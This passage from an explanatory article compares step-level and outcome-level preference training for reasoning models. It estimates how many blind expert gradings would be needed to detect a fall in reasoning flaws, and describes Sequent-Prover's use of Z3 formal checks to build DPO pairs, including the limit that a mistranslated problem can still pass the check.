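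No published study appears to have graded the reasoning steps of both models trained on step-level pairs and models trained on outcome-level pairs. Lin and colleagues had both kinds of model, Step-DPO and IRPO, but reported flaw rates only for KTO and Step-KTO. A convincing test would have experts grade solutions without knowing which model wrote them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flaw rate from 20% to 15%, it would need about 900 solutions with correct answers from each model, and more if the graders disagreed as much as the raters in the 2022 study did. Experts also cannot grade every solution. Mang and colleagues had to discard four problems because the solutions were beyond their annotators' ability or left them unsure.

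Formal checking avoids disagreement between graders by having a program verify the logic. In *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model translates each problem into a precise logical language and sends it to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold. The team then trained models with DPO on pairs of whole attempts. The preferred attempt had the right answer and a meaningful formal check, while the rejected one could also have the right answer but with weak formal support. Ordinary outcome-level pairs can't express this preference, because all right answers count as equally good.

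After SFT on well-supported attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 89.2% of problems correctly on all four tries, up from 64.1%. DPO raised this to 91.7%. The 37 tests cover logic, reading and general knowledge as well as arithmetic, so these scores don't measure mathematics alone.

Z3 checks only the constraints the model gives it. If the model translates the bakery problem with "a quarter of 72" instead of "a quarter of the remaining rolls", Z3 will confirm that 14 rolls are left. Ganguly and colleagues used the answer key and automatic checks on the translation to filter out many such attempts, but a faulty translation that gives the right answer could still pass.
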